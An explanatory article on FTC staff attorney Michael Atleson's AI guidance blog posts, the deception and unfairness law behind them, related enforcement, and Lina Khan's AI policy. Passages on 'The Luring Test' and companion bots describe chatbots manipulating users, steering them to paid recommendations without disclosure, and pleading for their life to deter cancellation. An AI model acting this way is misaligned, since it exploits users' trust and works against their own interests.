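# Michael Atleson's AI guidance and FTC policy under Lina Khan

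## The FTC's powers over AI and Michael Atleson's role

Michael Atleson is an American lawyer who worked for almost two decades at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. In February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he began a series of posts on the FTC's business blog that explained, in plain and often jokey English, how consumer protection law applies to companies that sell or use artificial intelligence. Congress had passed no general AI statute, so companies had to work out how officials might apply much older law to misleading AI products. Lina Khan chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025.

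Atleson was a senior staff attorney in the Division of Advertising Practices and had no vote on the agency's actions, but news outlets treated his posts as government announcements. After the first one, Fox Business reported in *FTC threatens to go after businesses that overhype AI claims* that the FTC had issued a warning, and PC Gamer's headline, *Stop exaggerating about AI, US government warns tech companies*, attributed the warning to the government as a whole. Companies did have a practical reason to care what Atleson thought, because lawyers in his division investigate and bring advertising cases.

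Atleson joined the FTC in 2006, after working for the Massachusetts attorney general and Maine's securities regulator, according to Weingarten (2025), in *Longtime FTC attorney leaves agency for DLA Piper*. He started in privacy and later served as counsel to the director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection and, for a little over a year, as a manager in the consumer and business education division. He credited Lesley Fair, who ran the business blog for years and filled it with puns, with giving him the "permission structure" to write as he did. The Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, gave him an award in 2023 for his writing on generative AI. He also co-led work on the FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, according to *Michael Atleson*, his profile page at DLA Piper, the law firm he joined in June 2025. He was lead counsel in the agency's case against the weapons-screening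 company Evolv.

Atleson's interest in AI came from an assignment. In a 2021 spending law, Congress told the FTC to examine whether AI could help combat online harms ranging from scams and deepfakes to opioid sales and terrorist content. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation* (2022), Khan thanked Atleson for "primarily authoring" the 82-page report. The FTC urged "great caution" about relying on the technology, according to Hunton's summary, *FTC Issues Report to Congress on Using AI to Combat Online Harms*. The commissioners voted 4–1 to send the report to Congress. One of them, Noah Phillips, complained that the agency had not consulted outside experts as Congress had asked, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Commissioner Says Agency Report on AI for Online Harms Did Not...* (2022), though Khan spoke of extensive interviews with stakeholders.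 Atleson told Weingarten that he finished the work "pretty obsessed with AI", five months before ChatGPT came out.

### Section 5 and its tests

Almost everything Atleson wrote about AI rests on one sentence in Section 5 of the FTC Act. That sentence, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15* (2018), bans unfair methods of competition and "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Congress exempted banks, airlines, telephone companies and other common carriers, and a few other kinds of business, but it did not limit the ban to particular products or technologies, so the ban applies to companies selling chatbots as well as those selling mattresses.

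The statute leaves "deceptive" undefined. The FTC (1983) supplied a test in a letter to the chairman of a House committee, now known as its Policy Statement on Deception, and the test has three elements:

- There is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. The Commission does not have to find a customer whom the seller actually fooled, and it judges an advertisement as a whole, so accurate fine print may not rescue a false headline.
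- The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances. A seller is not liable because a few people believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. If an advertiser aims at a particular group, such as the terminally ill, the Commission asks how an ordinary member of that group would take the claim.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do. The Commission presumes this for express claims, and usually for claims about a product's safety, cost or effectiveness.

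Obvious exaggeration that nobody takes seriously is lawful, but sellers have less leeway than they might expect. The Commission once refused to excuse the phrase "electronic miracle" for a television antenna because it appeared among other inflated claims and would have made buyers more likely to believe them. Two commissioners dissented from the 1983 statement, but federal appeals courts have since applied its three elements, as Ferguson (2024) notes in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*.

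Materiality matters a lot when a product or advertisement involves AI. Atleson gave Weingarten the example of a shoe advertisement. An AI-generated background alone is unlikely to concern the FTC, but the advertiser may have a problem if the shoes pictured differ from the shoes delivered.

The FTC can separately charge a company with unfairness, which does not require a false statement. Congress wrote the test into Section 5 in 1994. The Commission may call a practice unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it. A subscription service that hides its cancel button, so that customers keep paying after they try to leave, would be a simple case. Congress also allowed commissioners to treat established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary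 basis for finding a practice unfair. To show that a use of AI is unfair, the FTC's lawyers therefore have to identify an injury and weigh it against any benefits, rather than rely on unease about the technology.

The duty of substantiation is part of the law of deception. A seller who makes a factual claim also implies that there are grounds for it, and the FTC's policy statement requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" before they publish. The evidence required depends on the claim. In its answers to advertisers' common questions, the FTC describes a reasonable basis as objective evidence and adds that a company must have at least the level of evidence it says it has, so an advertiser that cites "two out of three doctors" needs a survey of doctors with that result. A company that advertises software as catching nine forged invoices in ten must have the test results on the day the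 advertisement runs, and a favorable result six months later does not cure the violation.

All of this concerns firms that deal with consumers, but AI developers often sell to other businesses. The important theory for them is "means and instrumentalities", under which a firm breaks Section 5 by supplying others with a tool for deceiving consumers. Ferguson traces it to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery*, a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that put false wool labels on its clothing. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means of defrauding their customers. The FTC made a similar charge in 1961 against a company that gave retailers fictitious "list prices" to show to shoppers, according to the opinion in *Regina Corp. v. FTC* on Justia.

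How much the supplier has to know is less settled. The FTC wrote in a blog post on liability for other companies' misconduct that the theory covers a firm that provides a false representation or a counterfeit item, knowing that the falsehood might reach consumers. Ferguson argues that a product with both honest and dishonest uses needs a stricter rule, under which the supplier must know, or have reason to know, that the particular customer will use it to deceive. This is one side's reading, from a dissent in an AI case, but the difficulty is real because a program that writes text or imitates voices has many uses, unlike a false wool label, which has only one.

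### Who speaks for the FTC

By statute, the FTC has five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent for staggered seven-year terms. No more than three may come from one party, and the president picks the chair, as Antitrust Law Developments explains in *Civil Government Enforcement*. Under Section 5, the commissioners decide together whether to issue a complaint. They must first have "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law and must think a case is in the public interest. They also vote on rules and on policy statements such as the one on deception.

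The commissioners do not vote on a staff attorney's blog post. It is staff guidance, which explains the law but binds neither companies nor the Commission. Congress authorized civil penalties for violating FTC orders and certain FTC rules, but it excluded interpretive rules, in which the Commission itself explains what the law means. No company could owe a penalty for ignoring Atleson's guidance, and FTC lawyers would have to prove in each case that the company's conduct met the test for deception or unfairness. The commissioners could also decide that their staff had misread the law.

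Readers often missed the distinction, and the posts did not always make it clear. In one of the 2023 posts, Atleson accurately wrote that "FTC staff" was watching how companies used AI. But a few lines earlier, when advising firms on what to do if the FTC came calling, he had referred to the agency as "us" ("and you want to convince us").

### What the FTC can make a company do

If the commissioners vote to bring a case inside the agency, the company gets a hearing, and if it loses, the Commission orders it to stop. The company then has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Many companies settle first and accept a consent order, which binds them to specified conduct in the future. Either kind of order deters mainly through the civil penalty for breaking it, which was up to $43,280 per violation in early 2021. Each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation.

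A first offence costs a company much less than a repeat one. As the law firm Perkins Coie explains, the FTC has no general power to seek civil penalties for violations of Section 5. It can seek them when a company breaks an existing order or certain rules, such as the children's online privacy rule. If a company exaggerates what its AI can do but breaks no such order or rule, the FTC will usually demand that it stop.

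One company's settlement also doesn't expose its competitors to penalties. Congress allowed the FTC to seek penalties from any firm that knowingly does what the Commission has already condemned in a final order against another firm, but it excluded consent orders from that power. If the FTC settles with one AI seller over a false accuracy claim, a rival making the same claim has only been warned. As long as the agency's AI cases end in settlements, they create little law for other companies, which is part of why lawyers looked for hints in blog posts.

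In April 2021 it became harder for the FTC to get refunds for consumers. For years the agency had sued directly in federal court under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to seek a permanent injunction, and had also asked judges to order repayment. It won $1.27 billion this way from Scott Tucker, who ran a payday lending business. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the practice in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021), ruling that an injunction governs future conduct and that Congress had not authorised repayment under Section 13(b). The FTC can still seek money for consumers under Section 19, but if a company has not broken a specific rule, the agency must first win a final order in its own proceedings. It must then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. This process can take years,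 and an honest but careless exaggeration may never meet the standard.

### AI cases and advice before 2023

Losing a model may hurt an AI developer more than a fine, and the FTC had turned to that remedy before Khan arrived. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app with a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. According to the FTC's announcement of January 2021, the company told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on. But it was on by default, and until April 2019 users outside Illinois, Texas, Washington and the European Union could not turn it off. Everalbum also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition, including services it sold to businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but it kept them.

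The legal theory was ordinary deception: Everalbum had made promises and broken them. More unusually, the settlement required Everalbum to delete any models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures, as well as the photos and face data at issue. The announced terms included no payment. The commissioners voted 5–0 for the proposed settlement, and 4–0 to make it final that May. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called it "an important course correction" because the FTC had previously let companies that broke data protection law keep the algorithms, as MediaPost reported in *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint*. A company that deletes the photos but keeps the trained model keeps much of the photos' value.

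Under Khan, the FTC used the remedy again in March 2022. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that they collected children's data without proper notice to parents or parental consent, and that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. Hundreds of users who had made that claim later changed their birth dates to show they were younger. The companies agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay a $1.5 million penalty. Unlike Everalbum, they owed a penalty for a first offence because the case against them rested on the children's privacy rule.

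FTC staff had published advice on AI before 2023. On 19 April 2021, staff attorney Elisa Jillson published the FTC's *Aiming for truth, fairness, and equity in your company's use of AI* (2021). She listed three laws that already applied to AI: Section 5, which she said would cover the sale or use of racially biased algorithms, and two statutes on credit reporting and credit discrimination. Three days later, the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital*. The law firm K&L Gates, in *FTC Issues New Guidance Warning That Bias In Artificial Intelligence Could Create...* (2021), thought the ruling cast doubt on how far the FTC could enforce the guidance, but told clients to take the post seriously because they still risked injunctions, legal costs and bad publicity.

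The post was received much as Atleson's would be two years later. The Next Web, in *US companies need to hold themselves accountable for racist algorithms* (2021), reported a "stark warning" from the regulator, and the privacy group EPIC, in *FTC: Racially Biased AI Violates FTC Act* (2021), attributed the post to the Commission itself. Jillson wrote mainly about discrimination, a priority of Rebecca Slaughter, then the acting chair. But one of the headings EPIC quoted, "Don't exaggerate what your algorithm can do", was about advertising, which Atleson made the subject of his first post.

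## What Atleson's posts told companies selling AI

Atleson started with advertising. In the FTC's *Keep your AI claims in check*, published in February 2023, he wrote that AI had many possible definitions but was certainly "a marketing term." Sellers tend to overuse hot marketing terms, and he expected AI companies to do the same. He asked them four questions but didn't set out the legal tests behind those questions, which matters because one of the four has little to do with advertising.

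### Claims about AI products

Atleson first asked whether companies were exaggerating what their products could do. He wrote that a performance claim is deceptive if it lacks scientific support, or if it is true only for certain users or under certain conditions. The requirement of scientific support is the ordinary duty of substantiation, but the point about conditions also applies to sellers who have evidence. Suppose a company has tested its hiring software on warehouse workers and found that it predicts fairly well who will quit. If the company then sells the software to hospitals without disclosing the limits of the test, it has left out a fact that would matter to the buyer.

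The FTC had already sued over cruder exaggerations. DK Automation advertised a "#1 secret passive income crypto trading bot" that would earn profits "while you sleep". This account comes from *2023 Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (DiResta, Genn and colleagues, 2023), a summary of a webinar that the law firm Holland & Knight held with Atleson that November.

Atleson next asked whether companies were claiming that their AI product works better than one without AI. Companies make such claims to justify a higher price or influence decisions about labor, he wrote, and they need proof of the comparison. A company that advertises an AI tutor as better than a human one would have to test the two against each other, because a study showing that pupils improve with the AI tutor does not support that claim. Atleson advised companies to drop the claim if adequate proof was impossible to get.

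Atleson's question about risk differs from the others because a company could ignore it without making a false statement. He told companies that they need to know the "reasonably foreseeable risks and impact" of a product before they sell it. If it fails or gives biased results, they can't just blame the outside developer who built the technology, or say it is a "black box" they didn't know how to test. This instruction has to rest mainly on unfairness, but the unfairness test concerns injury and doesn't mention foresight. Atleson partly addressed this in a webinar. According to DiResta and colleagues, he said that the FTC Act contains no explicit standard of reasonable foreseeability and the agency does not have to prove intent, but in deciding whether to pursue a company it considers what the company knew, should have known and did about the risk. Regular monitoring of a product and its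 vendors may persuade the agency to drop a case or ask for less. The instruction therefore reflects partly what the law requires and partly how FTC lawyers choose their targets.

Finally, Atleson asked whether the product used AI at all. The Commission presumes that express claims such as "AI-powered" are material, which makes a false label a simple deception case. He warned that FTC technologists could "look under the hood" during an investigation. He also pointed out that using an AI tool during development does not put AI in the product.

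### Tools that other people use to deceive

A month later Atleson moved from false claims about AI to false content that AI produces. He called the first the "fake AI" problem and the second the "AI fake" problem, and he thought the second was deeper. In the FTC's *Chatbots, deepfakes, and voice clones*, he wrote that fraudsters could already use AI to write phishing emails and fake reviews, build fake websites, and clone voices for extortion and imposter scams, all quickly and cheaply. A product used in these ways may work exactly as its maker advertised.

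Atleson wrote that the FTC Act can apply to anyone who makes, sells or uses a tool that is "effectively designed to deceive", even if deception is not its intended or only purpose. This resembles the means and instrumentalities theory, though he did not use the phrase. He also relied on cases in which the FTC had sued businesses for releasing potentially harmful technology without reasonable measures to prevent injury, reasoning that belongs to unfairness.

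Atleson wanted developers to consider obvious misuses at the design stage and ask whether the risk was high enough that they shouldn't sell the product at all. If they went ahead, they should take "all reasonable precautions" before release. He doubted that warnings or disclosure instructions would stop anyone intent on fraud. He wanted durable, built-in safeguards that third parties could not undermine by modifying or removing them.

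A company that sells voice-cloning software would not satisfy Atleson's advice just by banning impersonation in its terms of service. It would come closer if the software checked that the speaker had agreed to the cloning and customers could not switch that check off. Read literally, the advice also counts against publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone who downloads them can try to train the safeguards away. Atleson didn't discuss open models, and it is hard to know whether he meant to go that far.

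He was also skeptical of catching fakes after release. Detection researchers are in an arms race with the developers of generative tools, and a scammer will often have moved on by the time anyone spots the fake. He thought consumers shouldn't have to work out whether someone is using AI to defraud them. He addressed his last question to advertisers tempted to use celebrity deepfakes, who are liable under familiar law if they mislead customers with a fake person.

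### Manipulation and hidden payments

*The Luring Test*, which Atleson published on 1 May 2023, explicitly addressed unfairness. It opened with the film *Ex Machina*, in which a robot manipulates a man into freeing it. Atleson was concerned about companies using chatbots to steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about money, health, education, housing or jobs.

Atleson gave two reasons why people might trust chatbots too much. One is automation bias, the tendency to put too much faith in machines' answers because they seem neutral. The other is human-like design. A chatbot that says "I" and uses emojis can lead people to believe it understands them and is on their side. Chatbots also answer confidently even when the answer is fictional. He wrote that manipulation can be deceptive or unfair when it causes people to act against their own goals, and that a practice may be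 unlawful even if it harms only some customers.

Atleson's most practical instruction was that companies should separate advertising from the rest of a chatbot's answer, as they should in search results. He also said users should know if an AI product is steering them to a particular website, service or product because of a commercial relationship.

In an invented example, a user asks a budgeting app's chatbot where to borrow $10,000 for three years. The chatbot recommends a lender that charges 14 percent interest, although the user could get an otherwise identical loan elsewhere for 11 percent. It recommends this lender because the lender pays the app's owner $200 for every borrower, but it does not tell the user about the payment.

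Under the deception test, the misleading element is the failure to disclose the payment, because the user asked for advice and received what looked like advice. The FTC's lawyers would also have to show that a reasonable consumer would take it as advice. Atleson's point about automation bias helps them, since people know to discount what a salesman tells them, but a budgeting tool's calm answer gives them no cue to do so. The payment is also material, because many borrowers who knew about it would look at other lenders before signing. A clear "paid recommendation" label next to the lender's name would probably defeat the charge, but a sentence deep in the terms of service probably wouldn't.

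The unfairness test starts with the injury. With equal monthly payments, the borrower pays about $518 more in interest over the three years, and the app may have thousands of borrowers. The company would reply that the injury was avoidable because anyone can compare interest rates online. The FTC's lawyers would answer that the borrower had no reason to compare rates, because the borrower thought the chatbot had just done so. The company could also argue that referral fees keep the app free, which is a real benefit. But it could disclose the fees and still collect them, so keeping them secret brings consumers very little benefit.

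If the paying lender were also the cheapest, the unfairness case would probably fail, because borrowers would have lost nothing. The deception case could still stand, because it depends on whether the hidden payment was likely to affect the user's choice, not on whether the user lost money.

Some of the advice in *The Luring Test* is harder to derive from either legal test. Atleson wrote that people should "certainly" know whether they are talking to a person or a machine. Under deception law, whether they must be told depends on whether the difference matters to them, and someone checking a shop's opening hours may not care. He also told companies that this was perhaps not the best time to fire staff who work on AI ethics, since such cuts "might not be a good look" if the FTC investigated. Section 5 doesn't require an ethics team, but the advice makes sense as a point about evidence, because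 a company will find it harder to show that it assessed risks after dismissing the people who assessed them.

### Detectors, digital ownership and companion bots

In July 2023 Atleson applied the substantiation rule to software marketed as able to recognise AI-written text. He had said in March that such text is harder to identify than AI-generated images or audio, so an impressive accuracy figure needed good evidence. The FTC later acted against the company Workado, whose detector, according to an FTC official, "did no better than a coin toss".

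Atleson's August post was about ownership. Companies often invite people to "buy" digital books, films or games but sell them only a licence that the company can revoke, and he reminded sellers that customers must understand what they are paying for. The FTC had settled a case on this theme with Sony BMG in 2008, over CDs with software that limited how buyers could use them. Atleson extended the idea to generative AI. Passing off a model's output as the work of a particular human artist is plain deception. He was more careful about training data, writing that a company "may need to tell customers" whether, and to what extent, that data includes copyrighted material. Intellectual property is mostly outside the FTC's consumer protection work, but he gave a good reason why customers would care. A business that publishes a model's output could be liable if the output infringes someone's rights,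 and it might choose a different tool if it knew what the training data included.

*Succor Borne Every Minute*, Atleson's June 2024 post, addressed companies that sell chatbots as companions, therapists or stand-ins for dead relatives. It contains the best-known line in the series, "Your therapy bots aren't licensed psychologists," and "your AI girlfriends are neither girls nor friends". Most of the advice came from his earlier posts: companies should describe the service accurately, reduce the risk of harmful output, and label ads. He added a warning about privacy, because people tell these bots intensely personal things. He also said more about manipulation than he had in 2023, advising companies not to use a customer's attachment to a bot to sell more services or steer the customer to affiliated businesses. Nor should a bot plead for its life, like the computer HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space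 Odyssey*, when a customer tries to cancel, since guilt can obstruct cancellation just as a hidden cancel button does.

### Style, reception and the 2023 webinar

The jokes in Atleson's posts fit the style of the FTC's business blog. When the FTC started the blog in 2010, it promised readers "a minimum of ho-hum, a maximum of how-to", according to a later FTC post, and Lesley Fair, the editor whom Atleson credited, kept that promise for years. Atleson followed her pattern of opening with a film or a baseball player and turning to the law a paragraph or two later. When he left the agency, Fair told Weingarten that he could explain legal issues "in language everyone can understand", which she called a rare skill.

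Atleson's style brought him readers that staff guidance seldom gets. *The FTC has its eye on AI scammers*, in Popular Science, called the February post "vivid" and observed that the FTC was generally not known for flowery rhetoric. Amanda Marcotte, a politics writer at Salon, reported that the companion-bot post had gone viral. In *Why tech billionaires fear Biden — and fund Trump* (2024), she used it to argue that technology executives were turning to Donald Trump because the Biden administration pursued consumer fraud, which is a broad claim to base on a blog post about chatbots.

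*The Luring Test* won an award from Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology program, which had asked the public for good descriptions of AI and received hundreds of excerpts for its first Reporting on AI Hall of Fame. Atleson's was the only winner from a government agency, according to the FTC. The judges liked his grammar as much as his metaphor. He had written that "the robot was designed" to manipulate, which reminded readers that people had designed it, and he had specified generative AI rather than AI in general. Mentioning the design also has some legal value, because the FTC brings cases against the companies that design and sell chatbots, and blaming the chatbot obscures their responsibility.

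Atleson explained the approach more soberly at the Holland & Knight webinar on 7 November 2023. According to the summary by DiResta and colleagues, he said companies tend to look at AI as a technology, whereas the FTC looks at what happens to consumers. He said Section 5 was "more than sufficient" and the agency needed no further legal authority. He thought clear and conspicuous disclaimers could help, but they couldn't cure blatant deception or injuries consumers couldn't reasonably avoid. For practical steps, he referred companies to the FTC's policy statement on biometric information, such as face and voice data. The recommendations included assessing foreseeable harms before release and holding a product back if the company couldn't reduce the risk. This repeats the March post almost exactly, so the design advice was evidently deliberate.

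### The objection to regulating by blog post

Critics objected to both the form of the guidance and its reach. At an FTC open meeting in November 2024, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, called the agency's AI guidance scattered and often informal. He said businesses had to read through more than two hundred search results on the FTC's website to understand it, and that some of them were inconsistent. For example, a press release about the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used the phrase "AI facial recognition", but the complaint didn't mention artificial intelligence. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, Szóka and Jung (2024) proposed a single policy statement with concrete examples, to be issued after public comment.

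The speed of the posts strengthens the complaint. A commentary on JD Supra, a site where law firms publish advice, pointed out after the first three posts that an FTC case takes many months of investigation and negotiation, but "blogs can get out the door far more quickly". Its author saw a big difference between "somewhat grandiose statements" in a blog and an actual case, but still told companies to study the posts closely. Other lawyers did much the same. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC cautions against use of AI designed to deceive* passed the March questions on to clients nearly word for word. Trade journalists blurred the authorship further. Marketing Brew's *FTC continues to bang the drum about unfair AI practices* (2023) said "the commission" had reminded companies of their duties, though no commissioner had voted on the post. If a company's lawyers treat a post as a rule, the company may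 redesign its product to comply without ever getting a hearing at which it could dispute the rule.

The usual reply is that the posts created no duties. In July, DiResta and Sherman (2023) explained to clients in *The FTC Is Regulating AI* that, in the FTC's view, the same principles of deception and unfairness apply to AI as to anything else. Atleson himself had written in February that his message was "not new". The reply is convincing for most of that first post. Advertisers needed evidence for their claims long before companies sold chatbots, and it would be strange to invite public comment on whether they may lie about AI. The posts gave companies more warning of duties they already had.

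The argument is much less convincing for the March post. *Winsted Hosiery* concerned labels that were false from the start, so the Supreme Court did not need to decide what precautions the maker of a general-purpose text or voice generator must take. Atleson's phrase "effectively designed to deceive" also does not specify what the developer has to know. That case law also does not establish that warnings are inadequate or that safeguards must resist removal. The FTC's unfairness authority could support such duties, but only product by product. The earlier lawsuits Atleson mentioned offer some support, but they show what the commissioners at the time believed, which is weaker than a court's ruling on a multipurpose AI tool.

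The commissioners came to disagree about whether a company is liable for what third parties might do with its multipurpose tool, as Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. Andrew Ferguson rejected such liability in his 2024 dissent in the case against Rytr, an AI writing service, and the FTC dropped the order after he became chair.

Atleson mostly phrased the March advice as questions and recommendations, and much of it is sensible engineering practice whether or not the law requires it. But he made the mistake of mixing legal requirements with advice, so a developer can't easily tell that the ban on deceptive advertising is settled law while the call for tamper-resistant safeguards is a staff lawyer's view of where the law should lead. A sentence or two marking the difference would have answered much of the criticism without a vote or comment period.

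The FTC has since used a more formal process. In 2026 the commissioners voted 2–0 to publish a proposed policy statement on AI and sought public comments until 31 July, according to the FTC. TechFreedom (2026) had earlier urged the agency to seek comments, citing a 2017 Justice Department memo against improper guidance documents. In a comment on the proposal, Sayyed (2026) objected that the FTC was claiming binding effects it could get only through Magnuson-Moss rulemaking, the procedure Congress set for FTC rules on unfair or deceptive practices. Staff guidance has continued as well. In September 2026 the Bureau of Consumer Protection invited businesses to submit questions about genuine ambiguities in FTC rules and said it may publish its answers, CFO Dive reported.

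## The joint statement, Khan's op-ed and the OpenAI investigation

Two months after Atleson's first post, the heads of federal agencies began to make similar points under their own names. Khan and three other officials issued a joint statement in April 2023, and Khan published an op-ed in May. Neither imposed any obligations, unlike the FTC's demand for records from OpenAI, which the press learned about in July.

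### The joint statement of April 2023

Khan signed the statement of 25 April for the FTC. The other signatories were Rohit Chopra, a former FTC commissioner who by then ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB); Kristen Clarke, who led the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division; and Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* says that existing laws apply to automated systems "just as they apply to other practices". It defines those systems broadly enough to cover an old credit-scoring program as well as a chatbot.

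Each agency set out its authority and gave an example of what it had already done:

- The CFPB enforces federal consumer finance law. It had told lenders that the rules on refusing credit apply whatever technology they use, and that a model's complexity is no defense.
- The Civil Rights Division enforces constitutional provisions and statutes against discrimination in areas such as housing, lending, education, employment and voting. It had recently told a federal court that the Fair Housing Act applies to software that screens tenants.
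- The EEOC enforces the laws against discrimination by employers, unions and employment agencies. It had published advice on how disability law applies to hiring software.
- The FTC enforces Section 5 across most of the economy, so it can pursue the companies that sell these systems as well as those that use them.

Suppose a landlord rejects applicants based on a scoring program that marks down people of one race. The Civil Rights Division could pursue the landlord under the Fair Housing Act. The FTC could pursue the software company if it had advertised the program as unbiased without testing it.

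The agency heads named three sources of discrimination. The first is data. A dataset may leave some groups out or record past bias, and a system can also find patterns that stand in for race or sex even when nobody gives it that information. The second is opacity. If even the developer can't see how a system works, it is hard for anyone to know whether it is fair. The third is design and use. Developers may misjudge who will use a system or misunderstand the procedure it replaces, so a program that works well in one setting may discriminate in another.

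The paragraph on the FTC relied heavily on staff work. It linked to the 2022 report to Congress, which Atleson had mainly written, for the concern that AI tools can be inaccurate, biased and invasive. It then listed three things that may violate the FTC Act, each with a link to a blog post: automated tools with discriminatory effects (Jillson's 2021 post), unsubstantiated claims about AI (Atleson's February post), and deploying AI without first assessing and reducing its risks (Atleson's March post). It ended with the Everalbum and WW settlements, in which the FTC had made companies destroy algorithms.

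Khan and the other signatories described the three posts as warnings from "the FTC", although the posts were staff guidance. They also summarized the March post too broadly. Atleson wrote it about tools that help people deceive others, such as voice cloning software, but their summary would cover any AI product with any kind of risk. The summary is closer to his February question about foreseeable risks than to the March post they linked to.

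The statement had no more legal force than the posts. According to a note at the end, it was for information only, created no new rights or obligations and was not enforceable. The officials sounded tougher in the CFPB's press release, where Khan said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." The two documents showed companies that the chair agreed with her staff on these points. Khan had one vote on any case, but she also ran the agency, so her agreement made it more likely that FTC lawyers would pursue such cases.

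### Khan's op-ed in the New York Times

Khan set out her own view of AI policy in the New York Times on 3 May, two days after Atleson published *The Luring Test*. *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* (Khan, 2023) began with the mid-2000s, when Facebook and Google were growing quickly by offering free services. She wrote that the companies funded those services by tracking their users and kept their position partly by buying or locking out firms that threatened it. She thought this outcome was not inevitable, because policy choices had shaped it, and that officials now faced a similar choice over AI.

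The first risk Khan listed was market concentration. A few powerful companies control the cloud services, computing power and data that AI start-ups need, and they could use that control to shut out rivals or treat them worse. For example, a cloud provider with its own chatbot might charge a competing chatbot company more for computing. Khan also worried that if competing shops all let AI tools set their prices, the tools could help them keep prices high, as an illegal agreement would. The same tools could help a company charge each customer the most that customer would pay.

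Khan then discussed fraud, discrimination and privacy. Generative AI lets scammers quickly and cheaply write convincing messages aimed at particular people. Systems trained on flawed data could unfairly deny people jobs, housing or services, and those trained on private emails and chats could expose personal details. She wrote that existing laws covered both problems.

The fraud passage in Khan's op-ed lists much the same scams as Atleson's March post, and both cover the companies that supply the tools as well as the scammers. Khan said the FTC would look at "the upstream firms that are enabling them". Her wording is broader than Atleson's phrase "effectively designed to deceive", because a company can enable fraud with a product it designed for something else. The op-ed's concern about discrimination had already appeared in Jillson's post and the joint statement, and more briefly in Atleson's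 February question about biased results.

The argument about competition was Khan's own. Atleson worked on advertising, and his posts from that spring contain nothing comparable on cloud computing, mergers or price-fixing. Khan had made her name as a critic of large technology companies, and she ended the op-ed with two antitrust precedents. IBM started selling software separately from its computers while under antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s, which helped create the American software industry. The government also made AT&T open up its patents, which helped younger firms.

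Bove (2023) gave some of this history in the Fortune article *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way*. IBM had 70 percent of the computer market when the government sued it in 1969. The government dropped the case after 13 years, so the example shows that scrutiny can change what a company does, but not that the government had a winning case. Bove connected the AT&T example to the 1982 settlement that broke up the company, and cited a study that found a 19 percent rise in telecommunications patents between 1981 and 1990. But Khan's remark about patents better fits the 1956 settlement, which required AT&T to license its patents.

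Critics said the headline promised more than the article delivered. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Organic Folly*, a commentator could find neither the regulatory issue nor "the 'here's how' part", apart from advice that regulators be vigilant. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC’s Hands off Artificial Intelligence* rejected Khan's history, arguing that the online services she regretted had brought people convenience, often for free, and greatly expanded speech, and that anyone who disagreed could stop using them.

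Khan's answer to the first complaint was that enforcing existing law was the proposal. Explaining the op-ed at a Manhattan bookstore later that month, she said AI companies were not operating in a regulatory vacuum because laws against fraud already applied to them, according to CIO Dive. This answer is reasonable on fraud, where the law is old and the FTC's lawyers know how to use it, but less satisfying on competition. Khan did not say when a cloud provider's treatment of a rival becomes illegal, or how officials would prove collusion between companies whose software sets prices without any human agreement. Atleson's posts at least gave companies practical steps on consumer protection, but the op-ed came with no similar guidance on competition.

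The FTC followed up with a study in January 2024, ordering Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows it to study an industry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

### The demand sent to OpenAI

On 13 July 2023 the Washington Post reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, and published a redacted copy of the agency's civil investigative demand (CID). Reuters' *US FTC opens investigation into OpenAI over misleading statements* (2023) called the investigation the strongest regulatory threat the company had faced so far.

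A CID is a compulsory request for documents and written answers, which the law firm Benesch describes as an enforceable subpoena. The company can ask the Commission to narrow or cancel the demand. If it refuses to answer, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance. A CID isn't an accusation, and many investigations end without a case, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out in *Leaked FTC Civil Investigative Demand to OpenAI Provides a Rare Preliminary View*. The leak astonished the firm, since the FTC normally keeps consumer protection investigations secret until it sues or closes them.

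According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the FTC issued the 20-page demand to find out whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy and data security practices, and whether it had broken the law in ways that risked harm to consumers, "including reputational harm". Mintz (2023), another law firm, thought the second question mainly concerned false or disparaging statements that ChatGPT makes about people.

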